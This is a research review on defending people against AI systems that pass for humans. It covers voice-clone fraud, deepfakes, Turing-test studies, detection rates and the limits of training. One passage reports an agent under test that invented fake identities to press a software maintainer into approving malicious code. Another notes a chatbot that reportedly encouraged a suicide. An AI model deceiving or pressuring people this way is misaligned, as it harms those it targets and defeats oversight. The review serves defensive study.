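# Protecting people from AI systems that convincingly imitate humans

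## What are people being protected from?

AI systems can hold an open-ended conversation, speak in a voice copied from a recording and show a moving, talking face on a video call well enough that people sometimes take them for human. Imitation means an AI system passing for a human. Impersonation is the narrower case of passing for a particular person, such as a relative or an employer. Much impersonation relies on a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, or on a deepfake, which is an image, recording or live video in which AI has generated or replaced a person's face, voice or body.

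The ambition to build machines that imitate people is about as old as AI research. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game" in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) surveys present-day systems that mimic people. Developers can now simulate a specific individual, or a highly realistic invented one, and let the simulation talk freely with strangers, which the paper suggests may be new. Its examples range from software that writes email in its user's own tone to "Grandpa Brian", a Meta AI account that described itself as a retired African-American entrepreneur and had an invented biography. Plenty of imitation harms nobody (the survey also includes models that predict a given chess player's next move), so the need for protection comes from what imitation makes possible.

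### False belief, manipulation and attachment

AI imitation can deceive people about who or what is speaking. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "counterfeit people" refers to this deception. AARP, an American organisation for older people, lists "family in distress" calls that use voice cloning among current frauds. The person who answers believes a relative is on the line and in trouble.

Imitating a human can also help an AI system manipulate people. Manipulation is influence that exploits emotional or cognitive weaknesses or hides its purpose. A humanlike voice or manner gives the system more to exploit, because people respond with the trust and sympathy they would give another person.

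Some users of companion apps grow emotionally attached to a friend or partner they know is software. Olteanu and colleagues list long-term emotional dependence on such systems among the concerns raised in earlier research. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger lies in systems that persist and remember, because a company that designs a long-running relationship to foster an emotional bond can also use that bond to exploit the user. Both papers are conceptual, so they give reasons to expect this harm but do not measure how common it is.

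Each of the three can occur without the others. An AI system posting under a human name may argue honestly from true figures, so its readers are wrong only about who is speaking. A sales chatbot that identifies itself as a chatbot may still play on a customer's fear of missing out. The choice of defence therefore depends on which of the three is present. A notice that reads "you are talking to an AI system" corrects a false belief if people notice and trust it, but it tells the companion-app user nothing new and does not by itself weaken the sales chatbot's appeal to fear.

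### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion, the broadest of these three terms, means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion, which appeals to evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts. The paper treats deception as manipulation that instils a false belief. In its example, a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise persuades a client rationally, while one who shames her about her body manipulates her, possibly without telling her anything false. To extend that example, a coach who invents an alarming test result deceives her.

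Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts their accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure. An influential version of the bypassing view holds that manipulation is hidden influence. But most people would call it manipulative to nag a parent for a new phone or lay on a guilt trip, and neither is hidden. Pressure accounts fit nagging well but fit pure misdirection badly, because it involves no pressure. In 1978, Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas by proposing that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The encyclopedia entry points out that this leaves unexplained what the two halves have in common. The definition given above has the same drawback, since it also joins exploited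 weaknesses and hidden purpose with an "or".

Manipulation can be covert or open, and the difference matters when designing a defence. Exposing covert manipulation would defeat it, but when manipulation is open, a person can know exactly what the speaker's aim is, and that the speaker is a machine, and still give in.

In practice, persuaders often mix legitimate and illegitimate means, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) defends the broad sense of "persuasion" because a person or AI system instructed to change someone's opinion in an experiment will probably use both. The paper also says that targets of manipulation feel "played" afterwards and cannot make sense of their own motives, if they notice any change in themselves. An experiment that measures how far an AI system moved people's opinions therefore does not show how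 much of the movement was illegitimate, and asking the participants may not settle it.

### Who is behind the imitation

Fraudsters use AI to carry out old scams more cheaply or more convincingly. The FBI counted such cases separately for the first time in its report on internet crime in 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or about $40,000 a complaint. Those losses were roughly 4% of the almost $21 billion that Americans reported losing to all internet crime, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. AARP puts older people's share of the AI-related losses at $352 million.

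These figures are uncertain because they cover complaints that mention AI. The bureau thinks they may be too low, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes, and a victim who never learned that the voice was synthetic has no reason to mention AI. The figures could also be too high, because a victim may blame AI for a call that a human mimic made. The family-emergency call may not be typical either, since iTnews puts AI-assisted investment fraud at $632 million, which would be about seven-tenths of the AI total.

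A campaign that runs many accounts deceives people mainly about how many people hold a view. Fifty accounts that agree look like fifty people who have reached the same view, even if each message is accurate and civil. The encyclopedia's list of everyday manipulative tactics includes convincing someone that her friends will disapprove of her choice, and a campaign with enough accounts can pose as those friends. Exposing one account does little, since the reader still sees the other forty-nine.

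A company that designs its product to seem human usually does not want to hide that it sells software. Its motives are commercial, and Olteanu and colleagues cite research that links humanlike design to users' engagement, comfort, trust and spending. The risk is that users form long, private relationships with the product. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a conversational system can adjust its approach to each reply, can shift someone's views in steps too small to notice over a long exchange, and can do this in far more conversations than human staff could review. This can happen even if nobody designed the system to persuade. They mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after a six-week conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him. Rules can constrain a company more easily than an anonymous fraudster, however, because the company can be identified and located and wants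 to keep its customers.

The newest kind of actor is an AI agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps on its own) that poses as a person without being asked to. AISI's *Incident Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in August 2026, describes an agent under test that created fake identities and used them to press the real maintainer of an open-source software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive, though the institute cautions that it saw a small number of events under deliberately permissive conditions, and that it cannot be certain how far the agent believed the situation was a fictional test. If such behaviour occurs outside testing, penalties for fraud will be harder to apply, because no human will have intended the deception.

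### A call to the accounts department

Suppose a fraudster clones the voice of a company's finance director from recordings of his public talks, then phones a clerk in the accounts department to steal money from the company. Speaking in the director's voice, the fraudster tells her that a deal will collapse within the hour unless a large payment goes out to a new account, and that she must not discuss it with colleagues before the announcement.

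The fraud has to get through four steps, and it fails if any one of them fails.

| Step | What happens in the call | Defences that can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The call reaches the clerk | Isolation, meaning the removal or restriction of contact between people, or the decisions they make, and networked AI |
| Belief | She takes the voice for the director's | Her own unaided judgement; training in spotting fakes; identity disclosure; detection software; proofs of identity |
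| Influence | The deadline and the director's rank make her willing to pay | Careful thinking; training in pressure tactics; intent disclosure |
| Action | She releases the money | Verification routines, such as a call back to the director's known number or a second person's approval |

Identity disclosure here means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Intent disclosure goes further and tells them what the system's operator has instructed it to make them believe or do. A fraudster won't volunteer either, so in the clerk's case someone else would have to provide both, such as the phone company or the maker of the cloning software. Law has no separate row because it works at every step by governing what other people do. It can forbid the call, require the label, or make the bank responsible for checking the payment.

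A defence's position in this sequence determines what it has to get right. A defence that works on belief must distinguish real callers from artificial ones, and it can mistake either for the other. If the clerk hangs up on the real director because he sounds odd on a bad line, she has raised a false alarm. If she does this often enough, the company will tell her to stop. Calling back on a known number does not require her to judge the voice. She can be fully convinced that she has spoken to the director, make the second call because the rules require it, and still save the money.

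Several entries in the table are cognitive defences, meaning that they depend on the target's own knowledge, attention or reasoning at the moment of contact. These include unaided judgement, training and careful thinking, as well as both kinds of disclosure, since a label protects only someone who takes it in and acts on it. HSToday reports that the FBI advises people to "Take a Beat" and look for red flags, a cognitive defence they have to use while scammers are pressuring them. The software maintainer's refusal was also a cognitive defence. AISI observes that in several instances the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no reliable technical barrier as backup.

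Some routines, such as calling back to confirm a payment, can either rely on a person's judgment or be enforced by the system. If the clerk calls back only when she feels suspicious, the call is a cognitive defence, and the fraudster works to keep her from feeling suspicious. If the payment system will not release the money until a second employee has called the director, the clerk's state of mind matters much less, although the second employee must still do the job properly.

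The same four steps fit the other actors with some adjustment. In a campaign, the false belief is about how many people hold an opinion, and the action may be a vote. In the maintainer's case, the agent made contact and applied pressure but did not get the approval. The companion app fits least well. Its user chose the contact and knows it is an AI, so the defences in the belief row, the longest list in the table, have no false belief to correct.

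## Can people still tell an AI system from a person?

The clerk's first defence against her director's cloned voice is her own hearing. How well it protects her depends on how often people recognise an artificial speaker and how often they mistake a real one for a fake. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate these two rates. Someone who calls every voice fake will catch every fake, but will also reject every real caller.

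### Typed conversation

Most text-based tests use some version of Turing's imitation game. In the three-party version, a judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time and picks the human. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this game with five-minute chats in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Judges picked GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, as the human in 73% of its games. Two models from 2024, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, were picked in 56% and 21% of theirs. The figure for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was 23%.

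A judge who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human half the time, so LLaMa-3.1's 56% means roughly that judges could not tell it from a person. GPT-4.5's 73% means that judges noticed some difference between it and the humans, but mistook that difference for a sign of being human.

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 did this well only when the researchers gave them a character to play. The persona prompt, a written instruction given to the model before the conversation, asked for an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When the prompt only mentioned the Turing test, the two models' rates fell to 36% and 38%. GPT-4o's 21% also comes from games without the persona. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that most judges made small talk and that they tended to read typos, gaps in knowledge and direct, informal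 replies as human, all of which a slangy young persona supplies. Bergen's interpretation, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, is that the models can appear human but are worse at working out how to do so.

Newer models may be better at working out for themselves how to pass as human. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the game in Finnish in May 2026 with GPT-5.2, the most advanced model on their university's service. They expected Finnish judges to do better than American ones, because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. They gave GPT-5.2 the same description of the game that the players received and had it write its own prompt, rather than composing a persona for it. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's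 replies. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 picked the machine and 3 were too unsure to count either way. With only 33 definite verdicts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to about two-thirds. Even so, the result does not fit well with the idea that people can identify a current model most of the time.

The judges' reasons help explain the result. Half of the judges began by looking at language, and in the rounds where they relied on it, wrong verdicts outnumbered right ones by 35 percentage points. One judge cited a missing comma and a colloquial word form ("gonna" in the English translation) as signs of a person. Judges did better when they relied on memories, tastes and feelings, with right verdicts outnumbering wrong ones by 14 points, or when they probed for known weaknesses of language models, with a margin of 29 points. The 29-point figure comes from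 only 24 rounds and is just short of statistical significance.

#### Would more time or better judges help?

The main evidence that people can still tell the difference comes from *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025). The researchers argue that Turing's rules contain no five-minute limit, and they let 37 interrogators at a New Zealand university talk for as long as they liked. The games lasted about 14 minutes on average, and 36 of the interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023. The researchers conclude that a five-minute limit keeps judges from examining their partners properly.

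The time allowed probably doesn't explain the result, though. Temtsin and colleagues found no link between how long a game lasted and whether the judge was right. That is weak evidence, since only one judge misidentified the machine and a judge who spots it early has no reason to go on. Jones and Bergen's later replication is stronger evidence. They recruited 205 new participants and allowed fifteen minutes, and judges still picked GPT-5 (from August 2025) as the human 59% of the time and LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, according to Dolan. The Finnish games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

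The model and its instructions look like better explanations. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to make grammatical errors, but also to use formal language, answer in no more than two sentences, and rarely ask questions back. Apart from the errors, these instructions are nearly the opposite of the persona that worked for GPT-4.5.

Other critics question how well the judges did their job. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, point out that Jones and Bergen paid no bonus for a correct verdict, did not check that players understood the rules and had the same people play both roles. They also note that almost a quarter of the judges picked ELIZA over a living person, which suggests that some were confused or not trying. Rahimov and colleagues ran a stricter version with a comprehension quiz and a 50-cent bonus, and they report that an off-the-shelf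 model that could pass a simple two-minute chat failed it. But the stricter version was also longer and added a human for comparison, so it is hard to tell which change caused the model to fail. It also paid the human partner to help the judge find the machine, and a clerk answering a phone call would not have that help.

Little is known about whether experts would do better. Turing wanted judges who were not experts on machines, so Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer scientists. The Finnish result on technical questions is weak evidence that knowing where models fail helps, at least when the judge already knows that one of the two partners is a machine.

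The largest experiment, *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), came a little closer to ordinary life, where people usually talk to one partner and nobody has announced a test. More than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a single partner, either a person or a bot. They were right in 68% of games overall and 60% of games against bots, so they must have done better than 68% with people. The bots ran on models that are now more than three years old. Rahimov and colleagues add that some players pretended to be bots for fun, which would have made real people harder to recognise. Researchers have studied group chats less. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into anonymous three-minute, four-way chats, and the people still sometimes mistook models for humans.

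### Passing for someone the judge knows

A fraudster posing as a finance director has to imitate a specific person, which should be harder when the listener knows that person. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) test this in *Who are you?* with a "Personal Imitation Game". A judge chats with two partners who both claim to be someone the judge knows, then picks the one they think is real. The researchers built an AI system from ten years of one co-author's private messages and tested it on 20 of that author's friends and colleagues. Judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds against a friend posing as the author, but chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20.

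These samples are too small to show that the system imitates a person better than their friends do, or that it is less convincing than the person. Ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as seven to three about a third of the time, and twenty tosses give one at least as uneven as thirteen to seven about a quarter of the time. The system's true rate against the friends could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%, and the author's true rate against the system anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The second range includes both a system that fools friends slightly more often than not and one that they see through four times in five. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge this and base their claims on the method instead.

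The game's rules required players to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and barred personal questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" Without that ban, the game would be trivial. But a suspicious friend would ask that kind of question first, so the results probably overstate how well the system would do against a friend who was free to ask.

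Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a related experiment, the Individual Turing Test, which used ten years of messages from another volunteer. The AI replies failed to convince the volunteer's acquaintances but did far better with strangers, so knowing someone seems to give some protection in text. How much protection the clerk has depends on whether she has worked with the director for years or has only heard him speak at the annual meeting.

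### Voices

People are worse at telling a voice clone from the person it imitates than at recognising that a voice is AI-generated, and the first matters more for fraud. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Barrington, Cooper and Farid that tested listeners on clones made with a commercial system. Listeners said that a clone and a real recording came from the same speaker about 80% of the time, and they correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time. If half of the voices were artificial, guessing would have given 50% on the second task.

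The 60% combines clones that listeners caught with real voices that they accepted, and the survey does not separate the two. Listeners could score 60% by missing most clones and trusting nearly everyone, or by catching most clones and doubting many real people, a difference that would matter to the clerk's company.

Other work on voices gives somewhat higher figures. Sun and colleagues cite a large online experiment by Mai and colleagues in which people spotted 73% of speech deepfakes, with no difference between English and Mandarin. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners recognised 84% of the spoken dialogues that involved a machine but wrongly flagged 30% of those between two people. Holding a spoken conversation is evidently harder for a machine than reading out a sentence in someone else's voice. A fraudster can avoid the harder task by doing the talking himself while software converts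 his voice in real time.

Some listeners are better than others at detecting artificial speech. In one game-based study that Sun and colleagues review, native speakers did better than non-native speakers and older people were easier to fool than younger ones, while experience in information technology made no difference. Another study found that performance depends on the quality of the audio and on what listeners have heard beforehand about possible fakes. Prior warning is a concern for nearly every number in this section, because participants in an experiment know that some of what they hear is artificial and have nothing to do but listen for it, whereas a clerk handling a payment is thinking about the payment.

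### Faces and video

Chen and Goh (2026) showed 195 adults aged 21 to 40 short clips of public figures, half of them deepfakes, in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*. The participants caught 282 of 390 deepfakes (72%) and wrongly flagged 82 of 390 real clips (21%). They were equally confident about both kinds of clip, though they were less often right about the deepfakes. Odd details in faces were a fairly useful cue. Participants who relied on production quality were right less than half the time on both real and fake clips, which is a concern for video calls because real ones often freeze or blur.

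The conditions in that study may have made detection easier, because the clips showed well-known people, the fakes had been circulating on sites such as YouTube, and most participants were under 31. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026) asked 240 paid online workers, most of them over 35, to judge four clips each from two research collections. Workers missed 54.7% of the manipulated clips in one collection, where clips typically lasted about seven seconds, and 36.7% in the other, where they lasted nearly a minute. In each collection, they wrongly flagged 22.5% of the authentic clips. Clips with both fake sound and fake picture, as in a deepfake video call, were among the hardest, and workers judged about six in ten of them authentic.

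| Test | Material | Artificial items recognised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human or Machine?* | Spoken dialogues | 84% | 30% |
| Chen and Goh | Clips of public figures | 72% | 21% |
| Soprano and colleagues | Clips of about a minute | 63% | 22.5% |
| Soprano and colleagues | Clips of about seven seconds | 45% | 22.5% |

How often people recognize AI-generated material varies greatly with the type of material, but they consistently mistake between a fifth and a third of authentic items for AI. Soprano and colleagues report that a meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues also found manipulated videos harder for people to identify than authentic ones, and that brief training or feedback helped only modestly. They also cite work by Cooke and colleagues, who found that people performed close to chance on images, audio and video under conditions resembling ordinary internet use. That result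 may be the better guide to how well people judge still faces, such as the profile photograph of a stranger who contacts them.

Asking other people for a second opinion doesn't solve the problem, because when most people miss the same fake, they agree on the wrong answer. Soprano and colleagues collected ten judgements on each clip and took the majority view. False alarms fell to about 8%, but the majority missed 72% of the manipulated clips in the harder collection and 44% in the easier one.

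All of these clips were recordings. On a live call, the viewer can ask the caller to turn his head or answer an awkward question, but she can't replay anything and has to keep up her own side of the conversation. The figures for live calls could therefore be higher or lower than those for recordings.

### What is a suspicion worth?

Suppose that a listener flags 60% of fake calls and 20% of real ones, and that one call in 1,000 is fake. The first two figures are in the range of the results above. The third is a guess, and the true rate will differ a lot between a bank's switchboard and an older person's landline.

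Out of 100,000 calls, 100 are fake and the listener flags 60 of them. The other 99,900 are real and she flags 19,980 of those. So she has flagged 20,040 calls, of which 60 are fake:

$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.001}{0.6 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.999} \approx 0.003$$

About 0.3% of the calls she flags are fake. For each fake she catches, she doubts 333 real callers, and 40 fakes still get past her. Her judgement carries some information, since a flagged call is three times as likely to be fake as a call picked at random, but it is still very unlikely to be fake. The same arithmetic applies to detection software, though with different rates.

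This makes "be suspicious" weaker advice than it sounds, because it doesn't help people hear the difference between real and fake voices. I expect it mostly makes them more likely to call any voice fake.

A listener who is just as good at telling fake calls from real ones, but quicker to suspect a fake, might flag 80% of fake calls and 40% of real ones. She would catch 80 fakes instead of 60, but she would also flag 39,960 real calls, and the share of her flagged calls that are fake would drop to 0.2%.

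In UC San Diego's account of his work, Jones advises people to be more alert and "much less confident" that a stranger online is human. His results support being less confident. Alertness is harder to defend as a way to detect AI, because his judges were already highly alert, knew that one partner was a machine, and still chose GPT-4.5 over the human.

Real people are harmed when they are mistaken for AI systems. In an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges chatted with one partner at a time and correctly identified human partners in only 66% of the 793 analysed games that had one. People probably make this mistake less often in daily life, because most partners in the experiment were machines and the judges had learned to expect them. Still, a disbelieved caller may be a daughter who has crashed the car, or a hospital trying to reach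 the next of kin. Some people are also likely to be doubted more often than others. If slang and typos are treated as signs of a human, people who write carefully or who learned the language from textbooks will have to prove they are human more often.

A listener's suspicion of a voice is more likely to be right when something else about the call also suggests a fake. Suppose one in ten unexpected calls demanding an urgent, secret payment is fake. If the original listener still flagged 60% of fake calls and 20% of real ones, a quarter of the calls she flagged would be fake, compared with 0.3% before. Almost all of that improvement comes from what the caller asked for, which she can notice without judging the voice. If she relied on the voice to decide which of these calls to challenge, she would still miss 40% of the fakes.

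## Does training make people harder to deceive?

Companies and public bodies train people, hoping to improve those odds. Cue training teaches people the visible or audible faults of fakes, such as mismatched earrings in a generated photograph, so that they judge faces and voices more accurately. Workplace phishing training aims to stop employees from doing what a fraudulent message asks. Inoculation shows people weakened examples of manipulative techniques so that the techniques affect them less later.

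### Learning the faults of fakes

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, trained 524 adults to spot AI-generated photographs of faces. They first compared 500 generated faces with 500 real ones and listed the faults they could see in skin, hair, teeth, backgrounds, clothing and jewellery. They then randomly assigned each participant to one of five image generators and one of two courses. The general course, a five-minute video with ten practice questions, covered the faults of all five generators. The specific course was shorter and covered only the generator whose images the participant would be tested on. Both courses told people to look at the whole picture first and then zoom in on details.

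The table shows how often participants correctly judged whether a single image was real, before and after each course. Half of the images were real, so guessing would give 50%.

| Generator | General course | Specific course |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
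| GPT-5's image tool (2025) | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

The specific courses raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. The general course helped against the older generators but made people worse at judging images from Stable Diffusion. It barely changed accuracy on GPT-5's images, because people caught more fakes but also rejected more real photographs. False alarms also rose for StyleGAN3 and Stable Diffusion. In these cases the general course had much the same effect as a warning to be suspicious. Guo and colleagues found no significant rise in false alarms after the specific courses.

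Every participant took one of the two courses, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the task. The comparison between the courses is more reliable because participants were assigned to them randomly. But the specific course requires the trainer to know which generator the attacker will use. Someone looking at a stranger's profile photograph doesn't know what software, if any, made it, so the general course's results are the better guide to what an employer could expect.

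#### Why the cues expire

Forgetting does not seem to be the main problem with cue training. Five months later, 342 of the participants took the test again without seeing the course material, and their accuracy had not fallen significantly. They also did about as well on new images from the same generators, though the people who came back may have been keener than the rest.

The larger problem is that cues are faults in particular software, and developers remove them because customers want realistic pictures. The catalogue shows how quickly this happens. Among images of people wearing earrings, more than half from each of the three older generators had a mismatched pair, while none from GPT-5 did. Distorted teeth appeared in images from all three older generators but neither of the newer two. The newer generators' images had a polished, idealised look that untrained people noticed easily.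 That is why, before training, participants were better at spotting GPT-5's faces than StyleGAN2's, even though GPT-5's tool is five years newer. This look may disappear too, and Guo and colleagues expect any fixed list of faults to go out of date quickly.

Training can do harm when it teaches people to look for a flaw that fake pictures no longer have. Someone who has learned to check for mismatched earrings may trust a fake picture more when the earrings match than she would have without training.

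The same thing has happened with text. Kayne McGladrey, a security specialist quoted in IEEE Transmitter (2025), says that AI-written phishing lacks the warning signs that courses teach, such as bad grammar and odd formatting. But judges in the Turing-test experiments took typos as a sign that they were talking to a person. A typo can therefore make an email look suspicious but a chat partner seem human, and an AI system can be told to include typos or leave them out.

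#### Learning from feedback

Trainers could show people examples, tell them which are fake and let them work out the cues themselves, rather than teach a fixed list of cues. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge 40 videos, half of them deepfakes, and told them the right answer after each one. When the same people judged the same videos again in a new order, their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%. With a second collection of videos, it rose from 59.5% to 68.2%.

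These gains are small, given that participants had already been told the answer to every question. In the first collection, they corrected 44% of their first-round mistakes but also changed 18% of their right answers to wrong ones. They missed 39% of the fakes, down from 49%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at about a quarter. Because both rounds used the same videos, some or all of the gain may come from memory, and the experiment cannot show whether anyone became better at judging a new video.

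Participants also overrated themselves. At the end, they rated their confidence at about 78% for the first collection, 12 points above their accuracy over the two rounds. For the second collection, the gap was 13 points. Hashmi and colleagues did not ask about confidence before the feedback, so the feedback may not have caused the gap. Guo and colleagues measured confidence before and after their specific course and found that the course raised it. Higher confidence is reasonable for people who have improved, but it becomes a risk once the faults they learned to spot have disappeared.

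### Refusing suspicious requests

Phishing training has had far larger trials than cue training. Usually, an employer sends staff a fake phishing email, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake. Clicks are only a rough stand-in for a clerk's decision to pay, but the trials record what people do during an ordinary working day, when they don't know they're being tested.

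*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Each employee received one simulated phishing email in each of eight months in 2023. Members of the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. Everyone else who clicked saw one of four lessons. Each lesson was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and covered either phishing in general or the email that had just fooled them.

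The click rate in the four training groups was, on average, 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group. The wording of the email mattered far more. A message about their Outlook password got 1.8% of recipients to click, while one about the vacation policy got 30.8%. In every group, including the control group, between 30% and 32% clicked on the vacation email.

An attacker who writes to a whole department needs only one person to click. Suppose that he emails 20 people, that each untrained person has a 10% chance of clicking, and that their decisions are independent. The chance of at least one click is

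$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

If training has the trial's average effect, each person's chance of clicking falls to 8.3%, and the chance that at least one person clicks falls to about 82%.

The effect was small partly because few people took in the lesson. Only people who clicked saw a lesson, more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed 24% of them. So the 1.7 points measure the effect of the programme as employers usually run it, and are weaker evidence of what a lesson can do for someone who reads it. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were later about 19% less likely to click than others in the interactive groups. They may have been more careful people to begin with, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who finished the reading pages did no better than those who closed them.

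Compulsory training may not solve the problem. The hospital also required a security course every year, and employees who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

Other large trials have been at least as discouraging. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month experiment by Lain and colleagues on 14,000 employees, in which those who received training clicked more often than those who did not. In a smaller follow-up, training helped a little, but no more than an email warning staff of the consequences of failing, which suggests the benefit came from the reminder rather than the lesson. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm and concluded that the training was ineffective.

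#### The more favourable results

Some studies report larger benefits. Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025) describes a year-long programme for more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies, in which anyone who took an unsafe action had to complete a short lesson before going back to work. Unsafe actions roughly halved within six months. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), the paper behind that report, measures change against the emails sent in January, but nobody received the same email twice. In the hospital trial, one email drew 17 times as many clicks as another, so a fall over the year could mean that the staff had improved or that the later emails were less tempting. Comparing the staff with an untrained group that received the same emails would show which explanation was right.

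Controlled studies with volunteers also tend to find that training works. Help Net Security's *AI might be the answer for better phishing resilience* (2025) reports that, in a University of Bari study of 480 people, lessons written by a language model helped participants spot phishing. In a small pilot at a university, *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026), people with customised lessons scored 93 on average, against 85 with a commercial course and 82 with no training. Nobody tested them again later. Volunteers who have agreed to study phishing pay attention to the lesson, unlike most of the hospital's staff. These studies are evidence that people can learn the material, but not that an employer can get a busy workforce to learn it.

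#### When AI writes the message

AI will probably make the task harder. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reports a field experiment with 7,741 participants in which personalised AI-written phishing emails drew 2.4 times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about $0.03 each. Emails written by people drew even more clicks, but nobody can produce them at that price in such numbers. The experiment did not compare kinds of training, so it does not show whether trained staff would resist the personalised emails any better.

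*Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of personalised AI-written phishing, found that participants were often suspicious of a request to check a password or send a document, even when the message looked professional. The job title and recent projects that a model scrapes may not show how the person's office normally makes requests. The paper recommends teaching employees that personal details do not prove a message is legitimate, though it did not test any training.

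### Inoculation against manipulation

Inoculation is the most ambitious of the three approaches because it tries to change how people respond to many kinds of influence. The psychologist William McGuire proposed it in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. He argued that people defend a belief badly if they have never heard anyone attack it. An inoculation therefore warns people that an attack is coming, so that they have a reason to prepare, and then gives them practice by helping them refute a weakened version of the argument.

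McGuire's early experiments dealt with arguments against particular beliefs. More recent versions teach people about manipulation techniques, such as fearmongering or the false choice between two options, in the hope that they will recognise them in new messages. In *Bad News*, a browser game by Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues, players run a fake-news outlet and use the techniques themselves. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues also ran short videos about such techniques as YouTube advertisements in 2022. When tested within a day, viewers were about 5% better than other users at identifying the technique in a sample headline.

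The effect fades. In experiments that Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published in 2021, the benefit of playing *Bad News* lasted at least three months when the researchers kept testing the players, but had mostly disappeared after two months when they did not. The repeated tests seem to have reinforced the training.

#### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Critics argue that inoculation makes people distrust everything. A player who rates fake headlines as less reliable after the game may also rate true ones lower. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed data from earlier studies of inoculation games, using a method that separates better judgement from general suspicion. They concluded that the games had made people more inclined to call news false without making them better at telling true from false. The general course on deepfake faces had the same effect on how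 people judged GPT-5's images.

Defenders of inoculation have since responded with a 2025 meta-analysis of 33 experiments by Almog Simchon and colleagues, including van der Linden. It found that inoculation improved people's discernment without making them more suspicious in general. Because it draws on more evidence, it is the better guide to inoculation's average effect. But it combines many kinds of inoculation, and a particular game may still only make its players more suspicious.

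Nearly all of this evidence concerns headlines and social media posts, which don't change in response to the reader. A conversational AI system can drop a technique that isn't working and try another. Recognising a technique may also help less against open pressure. A clerk who notices that a caller is rushing them with a deadline may still comply, because real deals have deadlines too and the caller sounds like someone who could dismiss them.

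An older study, *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024), comes closer to the problem of an AI adviser that sometimes lies. Quiz players could ask for AI-written hints, knowing that some were misleading, and they followed a third of the misleading ones. Visitors to a machine-learning conference did not do significantly better than a group of mainly high-school students. This suggests that general knowledge about AI may not protect people, although the conference group played only 48 games.

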